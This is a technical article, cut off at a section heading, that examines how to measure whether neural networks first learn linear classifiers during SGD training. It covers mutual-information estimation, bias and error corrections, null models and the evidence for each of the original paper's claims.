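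Using a probe on the last hidden layer as L would also nearly guarantee a high explained share. The network's final step is a linear classifier on that layer's values, so a probe fitted to the network's predictions could copy them exactly. The explained share would then be 1 at every checkpoint, however complicated the network had become. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that claims about linear representations are well defined only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset. A report of an explained share should also state what input L received and which labels it learned from.

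### A procedure

1. Choose a two-class task with balanced classes and set the test examples aside. Train a linear classifier on the true labels of the training examples with the logistic loss, giving it the same inputs as the network. Check on the test examples that it is clearly better than chance and that the fully trained network is clearly better still.

2. Look for rivals. Train more linear classifiers with other losses, other penalties and random subsets of the training examples. New starting weights alone are of little use, since the logistic loss is convex. Compare the test predictions of those that are about equally accurate. If they nearly all agree, use the classifier from step 1 as L, bearing in mind that this search can miss rivals.

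3. If they disagree substantially, find T0, label the training examples with the network's predictions at that step, and fit L to these labels. Check that L's information about the true test labels is close to that of the best linear classifier.

4. Rerun the measurement with several choices of L, including the classifier from step 1, its closest rivals and one fitted to the network. Use the same checkpoints and test examples each time, and report every explained share, not only the highest. If the share is high with all of them, the choice of L hardly matters. If it is high only with the fitted one, the network resembles some linear classifier, but possibly not one that the true labels would have produced.

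5. Do the same on a task where one linear classifier is clearly best. There, the difference between the share for the fitted L and the share for the L trained on true labels gives a rough idea of how much the fitting adds.

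## Estimating the measure and comparing it with chance

Once L is chosen, measuring performance correlation mostly involves counting. At every checkpoint, the researcher runs the network on the test examples and saves its predicted labels. Each example falls into one of eight groups, depending on the network's prediction F, the linear classifier's prediction L and the true label Y. Dividing each group's count by the number of examples gives its frequency, and these frequencies replace the true probabilities in the formulas for I(F;Y) and I(F;Y|L). Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimate.

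Nakkiran and colleagues used plug-in estimates computed on the test set. For the conditional term they evaluated

I(F;Y|L) = Σ p(f,l,y) log₂ [ p(f,y|l) / (p(f|l) p(y|l)) ],

which has one term for each of the eight groups. Here p(f,l,y) is the fraction of all test examples in the group, and the quantities in square brackets are fractions of the examples to which L gives the label l. They repeated every experiment ten times with new random starting weights and shaded the standard deviation across the ten runs on their graphs.

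### A full table of counts

The test set for animals against objects has 8,000 photographs, 4,000 of each kind. Suppose that the network at T0 and L each classify 75% of each kind correctly, with these invented counts:

| L predicts | F predicts | True label | Photographs | Term in I(F;Y\|L), in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| animal | animal | animal | 2,700 | 0.0278 |
| animal | animal | object | 700 | −0.0245 |
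| animal | object | animal | 300 | −0.0219 |
| animal | object | object | 300 | 0.0375 |
| object | animal | animal | 300 | 0.0375 |
| object | animal | object | 300 | −0.0219 |
| object | object | animal | 700 | −0.0245 |
| object | object | object | 2,700 | 0.0278 |

The first term uses the 4,000 photographs that L labels "animal". Of these, 75% are animals, and the network labels 85% "animal". If the network's label were unrelated to whether the photograph shows an animal, 63.75% would be animals that the network also labels "animal". The actual figure is 67.5% (2,700 photographs), which is 1.059 times as large. The base-2 logarithm of 1.059 is 0.082, and multiplying it by these photographs' share of the test set, 2,700 out of 8,000, gives 0.0278.

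The eight terms add up to 0.038 bits, which is the information about Y that the network adds to L. The network is right on 6,000 of the 8,000 photographs, so I(F;Y) is 0.189 bits. Subtracting 0.038 from 0.189 gives a μ of 0.151 bits. The explained share is therefore 0.80, which is also the share Nakkiran and colleagues report for this task at T0. Real counts would be less symmetrical, but the calculation would be the same.

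### Why plug-in estimates of information run high

Suppose a network guesses at random on 100 photographs, half of them animals, so its predictions carry no information about the labels. It gets 50 right on average, but scores of 45 and 55 are only one standard deviation away. If the errors are evenly spread over the two classes, either score gives a plug-in estimate of 0.0072 bits, because mutual information rises with an excess of wrong answers just as it does with an excess of right ones. Chance deviations in either direction therefore raise the estimate instead of cancelling out, and the average estimate for such guessers is also about 0.0072 bits.

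A plug-in estimate of entropy, by contrast, is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N) nats, where m is the number of outcomes with non-zero probability, N is the number of examples and a nat is 1.44 bits. The Miller–Madow correction, from a 1955 paper by Miller, adds this amount back. Since m isn't known for certain, the usual version replaces it with the number of outcomes that occurred at least once, as Paninski (2003) explains in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*.

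Both of the informations in μ are sums and differences of entropies:

I(F;Y) = H(F) + H(Y) − H(F,Y),

I(F;Y|L) = H(F,L) + H(L,Y) − H(L) − H(F,L,Y).

With two classes, a single variable has two possible outcomes, a pair has four and all three have eight. In units of 1/(2N), the entropy biases in the first line are −1, −1 and +3, which sum to +1. Those in the second line are −3, −3, +1 and +7, which sum to +2. With 10,000 test examples, the estimate of I(F;Y) is therefore too high by about 0.00007 bits and the estimate of I(F;Y|L) by about 0.00014 bits.

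Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, shows that the bias for mutual information is (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N) nats when the two variables have r and s possible values. The conditional version follows from a theorem that Kubkowski, Mielniczuk and Teisseyre (2021) prove in *How to Gain on Power*. When F adds no information about Y beyond L, 2N times the estimate of I(F;Y|L), in nats, follows a chi-square distribution for large N, with (r − 1)(s − 1)k degrees of freedom, where k is the number of values L can take. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the average estimate is (r − 1)(s − 1)k/(2N) nats, or 1/N with two classes.

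Since μ subtracts the term with the larger bias, the estimate of μ is about 0.00007 bits too low. This biases the result slightly against the first claim, because it makes L appear to explain less than it does. The error is also tiny compared with the 0.151 bits in the example.

Paninski points out that, contrary to a common belief, mutual information estimates can also be too low. When the network gets every test photograph right, only two of the four combinations of F and Y can occur. The three biases are then −1, −1 and +1, so the estimate of I(F;Y) is slightly too low, though this is also negligible with 10,000 examples. Paninski proves that, whatever the true probabilities, the average shortfall in a plug-in entropy is at most ln(1 + (m − 1)/N) nats. For the eight groups and 10,000 examples, that is about 0.001 bits.

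### More than two classes

With ten classes, the 1,000 combinations of F, L and Y make the biases much larger. The formula gives 81/20,000 nats (about 0.006 bits) for I(F;Y) and 810/20,000 nats (about 0.06 bits) for I(F;Y|L). These values assume that every combination can occur, and the bias is smaller if many never do.

Suppose a ten-class network is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine classes. Its predictions carry about 0.45 bits of information about the label. If they add no information beyond the linear classifier L's predictions, the true explained share is 1. But with average biases of 0.006 bits in I(F;Y) and 0.06 bits in I(F;Y|L), the measured share would be about 0.87. Reducing the bias of I(F;Y|L) to its level in the two-class case would take 405 times as many test examples, or about four million.

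The corrections are less reliable when there are few examples per combination, which is also when they are most needed. They rely on a large-sample approximation, and Paninski finds that estimates can remain badly biased even after correction when there are about as many possible outcomes as examples. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 combinations, there are ten examples per combination on average, compared with 1,250 in the two-class case. But a reasonably good classifier puts most examples into a few combinations, so many of the others would hold only one or two.

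Another way to estimate the bias is to shuffle the data. Kubkowski and colleagues describe a test by Tsamardinos and Borboudakis (2010) that permutes one variable within groups defined by another. Here the researcher would shuffle the network's predictions among test examples to which L gives the same label. This removes any information about Y that F adds to L, so the average of I(F;Y|L) over many shuffles estimates the bias. If the network does add information, subtracting this average may overcorrect, because the shuffled predictions tend to fill combinations of F, Y and L that are empty in the real data.

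Nakkiran and colleagues note that their definitions extend to more than two classes, which they do without any change, and that preliminary results suggest the findings still hold. But they report no numbers for this, and the estimation method they describe does not correct for bias. They could safely omit a correction with two classes, but a ten-class measurement would need one, along with evidence that the remaining bias is small compared with the information that the network adds to L.

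### Random error

With two classes, random error matters much more than bias. A different sample of 8,000 photographs would give somewhat different counts. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk (2020), in *Asymptotic Distributions of Empirical Interaction Information*, derive a standard error for a quantity that is equal to −μ. Each example gets a score, the logarithm of

p(f,l,y) p(f) p(l) p(y) / [ p(f,l) p(f,y) p(l,y) ],

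and the standard deviation of the scores, divided by the square root of the number of examples, is the standard error. For the counts in the table it is 0.0057 bits, about 60 times the bias.

The standard error of I(F;Y) in the same example is 0.0077 bits. Errors in μ and I(F;Y) tend to go in the same direction, so they partly cancel in the explained share, which has a standard error of about 0.016. A 95% interval for the share runs from about 0.77 to 0.83. On the first-five-against-last-five task, both classifiers are right only 58% of the time. Again assuming symmetrical errors, a share of 0.74 measured on 10,000 photographs of that task would have a standard error of about 0.04.

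A bootstrap gives similar intervals without assuming symmetry. The researcher draws examples from the test set at random, with replacement, until the resample is as large as the test set, keeping each example's F, L and Y together. The researcher then recomputes I(F;Y), μ and the share, and repeats this with, say, 1,000 resamples. The interval for each quantity is the middle 95% of its recomputed values. Using the same resamples at every checkpoint also shows how uncertain the differences between checkpoints are.

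The bootstrap can also correct for bias. In *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013) assume that the average of the resamples differs from the original estimate by the same amount, and in the same direction, as the original estimate differs from the true value. If the original estimate is 0.0010 bits and the resamples average 0.0012, the corrected value is 0.0008. They recommend the method when the number of examples is at least the number of possible outcomes, a condition that eight groups and thousands of photographs easily satisfy.

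The shaded bands of Nakkiran and colleagues show a different kind of uncertainty, which is how much the results vary when training starts from new random weights. All ten runs use the same test photographs, so if these happen to favour L, they may do so in every run, and the bands would not show it. A complete report would give both the variation between runs and the bootstrap interval.

### The first steps of training

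The explained share is least reliable at the start of training, when I(F;Y) is almost zero. An untrained network may give every photograph the same label, in which case I(F;Y) and μ are both exactly zero and the share is undefined.

Soon afterwards the share is defined but depends heavily on chance. The table below shows how bias alone would affect the estimated share for a network that adds nothing to L, whose true share is 1. The test set has 10,000 examples, and the last column is calculated from the average estimates of I(F;Y) and I(F;Y|L).

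| Network's accuracy | I(F;Y), in bits | Measured share when the true share is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| 52% | 0.0012 | 0.88 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.0290 | 0.995 |

Individual measurements at 51% vary widely around 0.60. By the chi-square theorem, the estimate of I(F;Y|L) exceeds 0.0004 bits one time in twenty even though the true value is zero, and 0.0004 bits is more than all the information the network has about the label. A negative share at such a checkpoint would therefore mean very little.

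Bâ gives a similar example from motor insurance, with three age groups of drivers and four levels of claims. The mutual information between age and claims is only 0.0097 nats, but the bias with 100 drivers is 0.03 nats, three times as much. Bâ recommends correcting the bias in samples of up to 200 and considers the correction optional for samples of 500 or more. This advice would be misleading for early checkpoints, because the bias can matter even in large samples when the information being estimated is small. At 51% accuracy, the bias in I(F;Y) is a quarter of the true value even with 10,000 examples.

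A bootstrap interval for the share does not solve the problem. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that a ratio has no well-defined mean or variance if its denominator varies normally, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. When the data don't rule out a denominator of zero, a valid interval sometimes has to be infinitely wide. Ordinary bootstrap intervals are always finite, so a stated 95% interval can contain the true ratio much less than 95% of the time. Fieller's method, the classical alternative, produces infinite intervals when necessary, but it assumes roughly normal errors.

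Errors in information estimates are not normally distributed when the true value is near zero. Marinescu and Balcau (2025), in *On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence*, approximate the error of a mutual information estimate by a normal part plus a combination of chi-square variables. The normal part disappears when the two variables are independent, as F and Y are for a network at chance. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk's normal approximation for μ also fails in some cases, such as when neither classifier's predictions are related to the label.

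It is better to plot μ and I(F;Y) separately in bits from the first checkpoint, with bootstrap bands, and to add the share once the network is clearly better than chance. With 10,000 balanced test examples, an accuracy of 55% is a reasonable starting point for the share, since it is ten standard errors above chance. The researcher should fix this starting point in advance. Franz warns that intervals can be badly misleading if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is finite.

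This rule is a minor limitation on MNIST, where the network reaches T0 at 87% accuracy. It is a more serious limitation on the first-five-against-last-five task, because the network reaches T0 at 58% and the usable part of the first phase covers only three percentage points. For the sinusoid, researchers can generate as many test examples as they like.

### The null model

L would explain part of the network's performance even if their errors were unrelated, so even a precisely measured share of 0.80 has to be compared with this chance level. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the chance level with a null model, an artificial classifier called L̃. For each example, L̃ gives the true label with probability p and a random label otherwise. They choose p so that L̃ carries as much information about the label as L does. With balanced classes, the accuracy of L̃ is (1 + p)/2, so p is 0.5 for an accuracy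 of 75% and 0.16 for 58%.

L̃ is of no use as a classifier, because producing its predictions requires the true labels. Its errors are drawn at random, so they are unrelated to the photographs and therefore to the network's errors. When two classifiers' errors are unrelated within each class, μ equals the mutual information between their predictions, which here is I(F;L̃).

At T0 the network and L̃ are about equally accurate. If both have accuracy a, with errors spread evenly over two balanced classes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². The explained share for the null model is therefore

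[1 − h(a² + (1 − a)²)] / [1 − h(a)].

At 75% accuracy the share is 0.24, as it was for Ann and Ben when they glimpsed the coin independently. At 58% the two classifiers agree on 51.3% of examples and the share is 0.03, while at 87% they agree on 77.4% and the share is 0.52. The formula gives values within about 0.03 of (2a − 1)² for all the accuracies here. The null share therefore rises steeply with accuracy and reaches 1 for perfect classifiers, because one very accurate classifier can add little to another, even if their few errors are unrelated.

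Nakkiran and colleagues report these shares at T0. The last column applies the formula to their approximate accuracies.

| Task | Best linear accuracy | Share for L | Share for the null model | Null share from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0–4 against 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, first five against last five | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
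| Sinusoid | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The formula closely matches the reported null shares on two tasks and differs by 0.07 on the others. The differences would disappear if the accuracies were about 78.5% for animals against objects and 76.5% for the sinusoid, and the published accuracies are approximate. The result would also change if the errors were uneven or if the network was slightly more or less accurate than L at the chosen checkpoint.

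On every task L explains much more than the null model does, so the network's early errors are clearly related to L's. But the shares for L are also clearly below 1. By Nakkiran and colleagues' own figures, 20% to 26% of the mutual information between the network's predictions and the label remains after conditioning on L at the end of the first phase. They write that all of it disappears in that phase, but "most" would be more accurate.

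The shares for L are nearly the same on all four tasks, but the evidence is not equally strong. On MNIST, a classifier with unrelated errors already explains 0.52, so L adds only 0.27 to what accuracy alone would produce, or 56% of the distance between the null share and 1. The figure is 64% for the sinusoid, 71% for animals against objects and 73% for the first five classes against the last five. The last figure is probably too high because Nakkiran and colleagues fitted L to the network on that task, so animals against objects is the most convincing case. A raw share should always appear with its null share, especially in comparisons between tasks.

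### A discrepancy in the published figures

The paper's main text reports shares of 0.80 and 0.31 for the first-five-against-last-five task. The appendix table, the source of the figures above, lists those two numbers for animals against objects and lists 0.74 and 0.02 for the first-five-against-last-five task. Both the May 2019 version and the NeurIPS version have this mismatch.

The arithmetic supports the appendix. For a linear classifier with 58% accuracy, the null share should be about 0.03, which is close to 0.02 and far from 0.31. A null share of 0.31 would require both classifiers to be right about 78.5% of the time, but the accuracy axis of the paper's graph for this task stops at 68%. The main text most likely has the wrong task number, so 0.80 and 0.31 are best cited as results for animals against objects.

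### What beating the null model establishes

Nakkiran and colleagues conclude from the comparison that early learning is biased specifically towards linear functions, and not towards just any function with better-than-chance accuracy. The comparison does not fully support this conclusion, because the null model's errors fall on photographs at random, while almost any classifier that learns from images will do worse on dark, blurred or unusual ones. A non-linear classifier, such as a decision tree with 75% accuracy, might therefore also explain more of the network's performance than the null model does. A better test is to train several non-linear classifiers to the same accuracy as L, without reference to the network, and check whether L explains more than they do.

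The null model L̃ errs equally often in both classes, while real classifiers often make more errors in one than in the other. A researcher can instead shuffle L's own predictions among the test examples that have the same true label. This preserves L's error rate in each class and its information about the label, and breaks only the link between its errors and particular photographs. Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times gives a range of null shares for the actual test set without assuming balanced classes or evenly spread errors.

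## Reading the curves over a training run

Nakkiran and colleagues plotted the network's I(F;Y) and μ, in bits, against training time for each of their four tasks. Each graph also marks how much information the best linear classifier carries. If both of the paper's claims hold, the two curves rise together to about that level, then μ stays flat while I(F;Y) keeps rising.

### The networks and their training

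The networks for the three image tasks were convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in an image, so it responds to a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears. These networks had four convolutional layers, each with 32 filters of size 3 by 3. After each of the first two layers, a pooling step kept only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. The convolutional layers were followed by two ordinary layers of 2,000 units and a single output unit. The network for the sinusoid, whose inputs have no spatial layout, was simpler, with two layers of 256 units.

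Nakkiran and colleagues trained all of these with plain SGD on the logistic loss, the same loss they used for L. Each step used a batch of 64 images, or 32 examples of the sinusoid. The step size, which scales every weight change, was 0.001 for the image networks and 0.01 for the sinusoid. They kept it fairly small to see early training in detail. They also left out the usual methods of discouraging complicated solutions, such as penalties on large weights and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Any preference for simple functions therefore had to come from SGD, the architecture, the starting weights or the data.

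### The four graphs

The graphs cover very different lengths of training and ranges of accuracy. The table gives approximate values read from their axes. The formula 1 − h(accuracy) converts between bits and accuracy.

| Task | Epochs shown | Information in L, in bits | Top of the information scale, in bits | Accuracy near the top of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0–4 against 5–9 | 48 | 0.443 | 0.8 | 97% |
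| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 280 | 0.189 | 0.7 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, first five against last five | 90 | 0.019 | 0.1 | 68% |
| Sinusoid | 24 | 0.278 | 1.0 | 99% |

On MNIST the linear classifier's level is more than halfway up the graph, so the first phase accounts for much of what the network learns. For animals against objects and for the sinusoid, it is a little over a quarter of the way up. On the first-five-against-last-five task it is about a fifth of the way up, but the whole scale covers only a tenth of a bit. Animals against objects has by far the longest run, at 280 epochs, which is 175,000 steps with 40,000 training images and batches of 64.

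On all four tasks, Nakkiran and colleagues report the pattern their claims predict. Theodosis adds that the curves separate only very near the point where the linear classifier can explain no more of the network's performance.

### Three phases

Nakkiran and colleagues divide training into three phases. The first ends at T0, when the network carries as much information about the label as L does. In the second, the network improves beyond L. In the third, it overfits, meaning here that training accuracy keeps rising while test accuracy stays the same.

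| Quantity | Before T0 | After T0 | Overfitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training accuracy | rises | rises | rises |
| Test accuracy and I(F;Y) | rise | rise | flat |
| μ | rises with I(F;Y) | flat, near I(L;Y) | flat |
| I(F;Y\|L), what the network adds to L | near 0 | rises | flat |
| I(L;Y\|F), what L adds to the network | falls | near 0 | near 0 |

The last row is the easiest place to look for forgetting. An untrained network has no information about the label, so I(L;Y|F) starts at the full I(L;Y). It falls as the network learns the information about the label that L contains. If the network later lost some of this information, L would again add something to the network's prediction, and the curve would turn upwards.

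The table simplifies what happens around T0, because the plateau in μ cannot begin exactly at that step. The two classifiers carry equal information at T0, so the network adds as much to L as L adds to the network. In the worked example for animals against objects, where the explained share is 0.80, each adds 0.038 bits, so the network still lacks a fifth of L's information. To level off at I(L;Y), μ has to rise by another quarter after T0, from 0.151 to 0.189 bits. On the sinusoid, where the share at T0 is 0.74, it has to rise by about a third.

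### How much of the early progress is linear?

At T0, L leaves a fifth to a quarter of the network's information unexplained, although the first claim is that L explains "almost all" of the network's performance up to T0.

Part of the answer is that T0 is the least favourable step in the first phase. If the curves separate only towards the end, as Theodosis describes, the share is closer to 1 for most of the phase, and "almost all" is a fair description of that part. But the share at T0 is cumulative, so it may not reveal a sharp change shortly before. Suppose that L fully explained the network up to 70% accuracy, where I(F;Y) is 0.119 bits. By T0, at 75%, the network has gained another 0.070 bits. Since μ is then 0.151, L explains only 0.032 of these, or 46%. In this hypothetical case, the last five percentage points before T0 would come mostly from something other than L. Anyone repeating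 the experiment could check this by comparing the change in μ with the change in I(F;Y) between neighbouring checkpoints.

A share of 1 is also a very strict standard at T0. A network that is less accurate than L can reach it by being a noisy copy of L, but once the network carries as much information as L, it must give the same label as L on every example, or the opposite label on every example. If both classifiers are 75% accurate and their errors are spread evenly, 95% agreement gives a share of 0.94. The observed share of 0.80 corresponds to 85% agreement, compared with the 62.5% expected by chance.

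The unexplained part could still be linear, because a network that had learned a slightly different linear classifier from L would also have a share below 1. This explanation is weaker for the first-five-against-last-five task, where the researchers fitted L to the network's own predictions at T0 and the share was still only 0.74. Either the fitting missed a better linear match, or the network had already learned something non-linear by then. The second seems more likely to me than a large failure of fitting, though we can't tell from the published numbers.

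Nakkiran and colleagues qualify this elsewhere in the paper, where they call the separation between the phases relatively clean "though not perfect" and expect some learning of simpler and more complex functions to overlap in time. Their data support a version of the first claim in which L explains nearly all of the network's performance early on and most of the total by T0.

### Linear predictions from a curved boundary

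The first claim does not require a linear decision boundary. In the earlier illustration by Nakkiran and colleagues, a network trained on points lying almost on a single line predicted much like a linear classifier, although its boundary was strongly curved in regions away from the points. A linear classifier divides that line at a single point, with one class on each side. The network, which had three layers of 100 units each, only had to change its prediction at about the same place to agree with the linear classifier on nearly all the data. The training set did not determine the shape of the network's boundary on either side of the line.

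They also trained this kind of network on points spread evenly in all directions around a centre, with 10% of the labels wrong. The data now surrounded the boundary, and the boundary itself became straighter in the early steps, then later bent to fit the wrong labels.

Photographs are probably more like the first case, since they fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. A high explained share on CIFAR-10 test images therefore doesn't show that the network would behave like L on drawings, random noise or images altered to mislead it.

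### Does the network keep the linear part?

The evidence for the second claim is that μ stays near I(L;Y) after T0, but high accuracy alone pushes μ towards that value. A perfect classifier has μ = I(L;Y) even if it first learned the photographs that L gets wrong, or if it forgot everything it had learned by T0 and then learned it again.

Accurate but imperfect networks have nearly the same problem. Suppose that L is right on 75% of photographs, the network is right on 95%, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 72.5% of photographs, so μ is 1 − h(0.725), or 0.151 bits, which is 80% of the maximum of 0.189 bits. μ had the same value at T0 in the worked example, where the two classifiers' errors were strongly related. The relation could therefore disappear completely between T0 and the end of training, and μ could still end at its T0 value.

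Where the network's remaining errors fall does make some difference:

| Errors of a network with 95% accuracy | μ, in bits | Fraction of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on photographs that L gets right | 0.097 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated to L's errors | 0.151 | 0.80 |
| All on photographs that L gets wrong | 0.172 | 0.91 |

The first network makes as many errors as its accuracy allows on the photographs that L classifies correctly, yet its μ is still more than half the maximum. The last network classifies all of those photographs correctly, but its μ is only 0.021 bits higher than that of the network with unrelated errors. With 8,000 test photographs, that difference is about three standard errors, so a researcher could detect it, but it would be hard to see on a graph whose scale runs to 0.7 bits.

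The same calculation shows how much of the plateau would result from accuracy alone on each task. It uses accuracies near the top of the graphs' scales, so the last column is somewhat too high for any network whose final accuracy was lower.

| Task | Accuracy of L | Accuracy of the network | Fraction of the maximum μ with unrelated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, first five against last five | 58% | 68% | 0.13 |
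| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 75% | 95% | 0.80 |
| MNIST, 0–4 against 5–9 | 87% | 97% | 0.87 |
| Sinusoid | 80% | 99% | 0.96 |

The plateau is thus weak evidence on three of the four tasks, and hardly evidence at all on the sinusoid. It is stronger evidence on the first-five-against-last-five task, where a classifier with unrelated errors would have a μ of about 0.002 bits. The plateau there is near 0.019 bits, so the network's predictions are still closely related to L's. The researchers fitted L to the network at T0, which helps here because L then summarizes what that network had learned by that step. But a network with 68% accuracy still has a lot to learn on this task, since a larger network in the same paper exceeds 90%. The strongest evidence may therefore come from the middle phase and tell us less about overfitting.

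Nakkiran and colleagues report the null model's share only at T0. The most useful addition would be to repeat the comparison at every later checkpoint, by shuffling L's predictions within each true class, computing μ for the shuffled predictions, and plotting it beside the curve for L. If the network keeps a specific relation to L, a gap remains between the two curves. That gap could be as small as 0.012 bits on the sinusoid, but generating a larger test set would make it measurable.

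It would also help to report the network's accuracy separately on the examples L gets right and the ones it gets wrong. The informal version of the second claim is about the examples L gets right, and μ measures performance on them only indirectly.

### A theorem about overfitting

Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a version of the second claim for an artificial problem. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of d numbers. The first number equals y with probability 1 − p and −y with probability p, where p is at most one half. Of the other d − 1 numbers, one chosen at random is 1 and the rest are 0.

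The first number is the signal, and a classifier that uses only its sign is right on a fraction 1 − p of examples. The position of the 1 is unrelated to the label, but a learner can use it to memorize the training examples. The theorem assumes that the number of training examples, n, is much smaller than the square root of d, so each example almost certainly has its own position. With 100 examples and a million positions, for instance, the chance that at least two share a position is about 0.5%.

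A linear classifier can fit the training set by ignoring the signal and giving each example's own position a weight equal to its label. It then gets every training example right but does no better than chance on new examples, which nearly always have new positions. By the theorem, SGD avoids such solutions when it trains a linear classifier w to minimize the average of (1 − y w·x)² from suitable starting weights. The first weight must start at −n^0.99 or higher, and every other weight must start between −(1 − 2p − ε) and 1 − 2p − ε for some small positive ε. With high probability, training accuracy then approaches 1 and accuracy on new data approaches 1 − p.

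A case with p = 0.1 and all weights starting at zero shows why. SGD changes a weight only if the corresponding number is non-zero in some training example. All the examples share the first number, and its weight settles at about 0.8, which is 1 − 2p. For an example with a correct signal and the label +1, the first number contributes 0.8 towards the target of 1, and the weight at the example's own position supplies the other 0.2. If the signal is wrong, the first number contributes −0.8, and the example's own weight must supply 1.8. The classifier thus memorizes every wrong signal in the training set. But a new example almost always has a position that SGD never touched, where the weight is still zero, so the prediction follows the signal and is right 90% of the time.

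The limit on the starting weights matters because SGD leaves most of them unchanged. If they started at +2 or −2 at random, they would outweigh the signal on new examples, and the classifier would be about 50% accurate on those examples despite fitting the whole training set.

If L is the classifier that uses only the signal and SGD starts from L, μ barely falls in the long run, as expected from the second claim. Overfitting does no harm here because the memorized information is stored in places that almost never affect predictions on new data.

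One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues called the theorem "only a toy example" with little relevance to the rest of the work. That seems a fair judgement of its scope. The trained model is linear, so it has no middle phase in which it could learn something more complex and lose the linear part. The problem also keeps signal and noise in separate coordinates, whereas every pixel of a photograph can contain both. The theorem shows that a model can fit wrong labels perfectly and still keep a simple rule, but it has no bearing on the first claim.

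### Was the early bias already known?

The reviewer who had doubted the measure also doubted that Nakkiran and colleagues' first claim was new. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Rahaman and colleagues, used Fourier analysis, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies. It found that networks first learn low-frequency functions, which vary slowly across the whole input space. The reviewer argued that this already implied that a network is close to linear at the start of training.

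A network biased towards low frequencies does not necessarily learn a linear function first. The product of two inputs varies slowly near zero, but no weighted sum of the two reproduces it, so a network with this bias could still learn the product early. The bias also doesn't determine how much of a network's success on MNIST or CIFAR-10 a linear classifier would account for, which the 2019 experiments measured.

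After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer withdrew part of the objection and wrote that the Fourier results do not, strictly speaking, explain the paper's observations. The reviewer still did not consider the observations entirely new, citing another paper that showed networks learning low frequencies first on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The meta-review of Nakkiran and colleagues' paper described SGD's tendency towards roughly linear models as "folklore knowledge" and credited the paper with formalizing it. By that account the contribution is mainly the measurement, which makes the lack of a null comparison late in training more regrettable.

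### Why linear functions might come first

A reviewer of Nakkiran and colleagues' paper called its theorem a toy example and complained that the paper gave no intuition for why the early phase of training is linear. Nakkiran and colleagues left this as an open problem. Hu and colleagues later proved early linear behaviour for certain networks, and a more recent calculation gives a similar result for a different kind of network.

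Narovlansky and Hanin (2026), in *Early learning in large residual networks*, studied networks in which each layer adds a small correction to the values it receives. They calculated the network's output after one, two and three steps of gradient descent, using all the training examples at each step. They let the width and depth of the network grow without limit, then the number of training examples, and finally the number of inputs. In that limit, the network can learn only a linear function early in training. The formulas also contain squares, products and higher powers of the inputs, but their coefficients shrink as the number of inputs grows, and those of higher powers shrink faster.

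They checked this in experiments with the quantity

|f(2x) + f(0) − 2f(x)|,

where f(x) is the network's output for input x. It is zero for any linear function, with or without a constant term. In trained networks it fell as the number of inputs rose.

This result is in one way stronger than the first claim, since it describes the output as a function of the inputs and not just the predicted labels on test data. But its assumptions are further from practice. The inputs follow a normal distribution, which photographs do not, and three steps is a tiny part of a run that lasts tens of thousands. Narovlansky and Hanin regard the finding as a problem for this kind of theory, because if the idealized network can learn only linear functions early on, it may be too rigid a model of how real networks learn useful features.

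A network can also change in complicated ways internally while its predictions remain linear. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) contrasts the early studies, which found dynamics close to those of linear models, with later work that found complex and unstable changes in the same period, with lasting effects on the trained network. Both findings can be true because μ depends only on predicted labels, which can follow a linear classifier while the weights change erratically.

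### A constant output comes before the linear phase

Networks may learn something even simpler before they learn a linear function. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues found that networks start by producing the same output for every input. This output is the constant with the lowest loss, which for squared error is the average of the training labels.

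They proved this for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps, under certain symmetry conditions on the data. The networks also need bias terms, which are adjustable constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. A bias term acts like an extra input that equals 1 for every example. These networks learn stronger patterns in the training set faster, and a feature that all the examples share is the strongest pattern. The network therefore learns the average label before it learns to tell the examples apart.

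Rubruck and colleagues observed the same early stage in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. It appeared even without bias terms, apparently because the images have so much in common. The effect disappeared when they placed each class of digit in its own part of a larger image, which removed the overlap between classes. People who learned a similar task over three days also showed an early bias towards the most common labels.

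This stage does not appear in the curves, because I(F;Y) and μ are both zero for a network that gives every example the same label. It should also be short on the four tasks of Nakkiran and colleagues, because the classes are balanced and the best constant output is therefore 0.5, usually close to where an untrained network starts. With very unbalanced classes, accuracy would climb during this stage while the information curves stayed at zero.

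Rounding can make the flat stretch at the start look longer than it should. Suppose an early network gives animals an average output of 0.53 and objects 0.51, with every individual output above 0.5. Its outputs already distinguish the classes to some extent, but rounding gives them all the same label, so I(F;Y) is zero. To check whether rounding caused a slow start, a researcher can recompute the curves at the first few checkpoints using the median output on the training images as the threshold instead of 0.5, so that about half of the examples receive each label.

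## Replacing the linear classifier with stronger reference models

A network can distinguish animals from objects with about 95% accuracy, while the best linear classifier reaches only 75%. To see what explains the network's later progress, researchers can replace the linear classifier L with a stronger reference classifier when computing performance correlation. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that there is a series of increasingly strong reference classifiers, starting with the linear one.

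### The ladder conjecture

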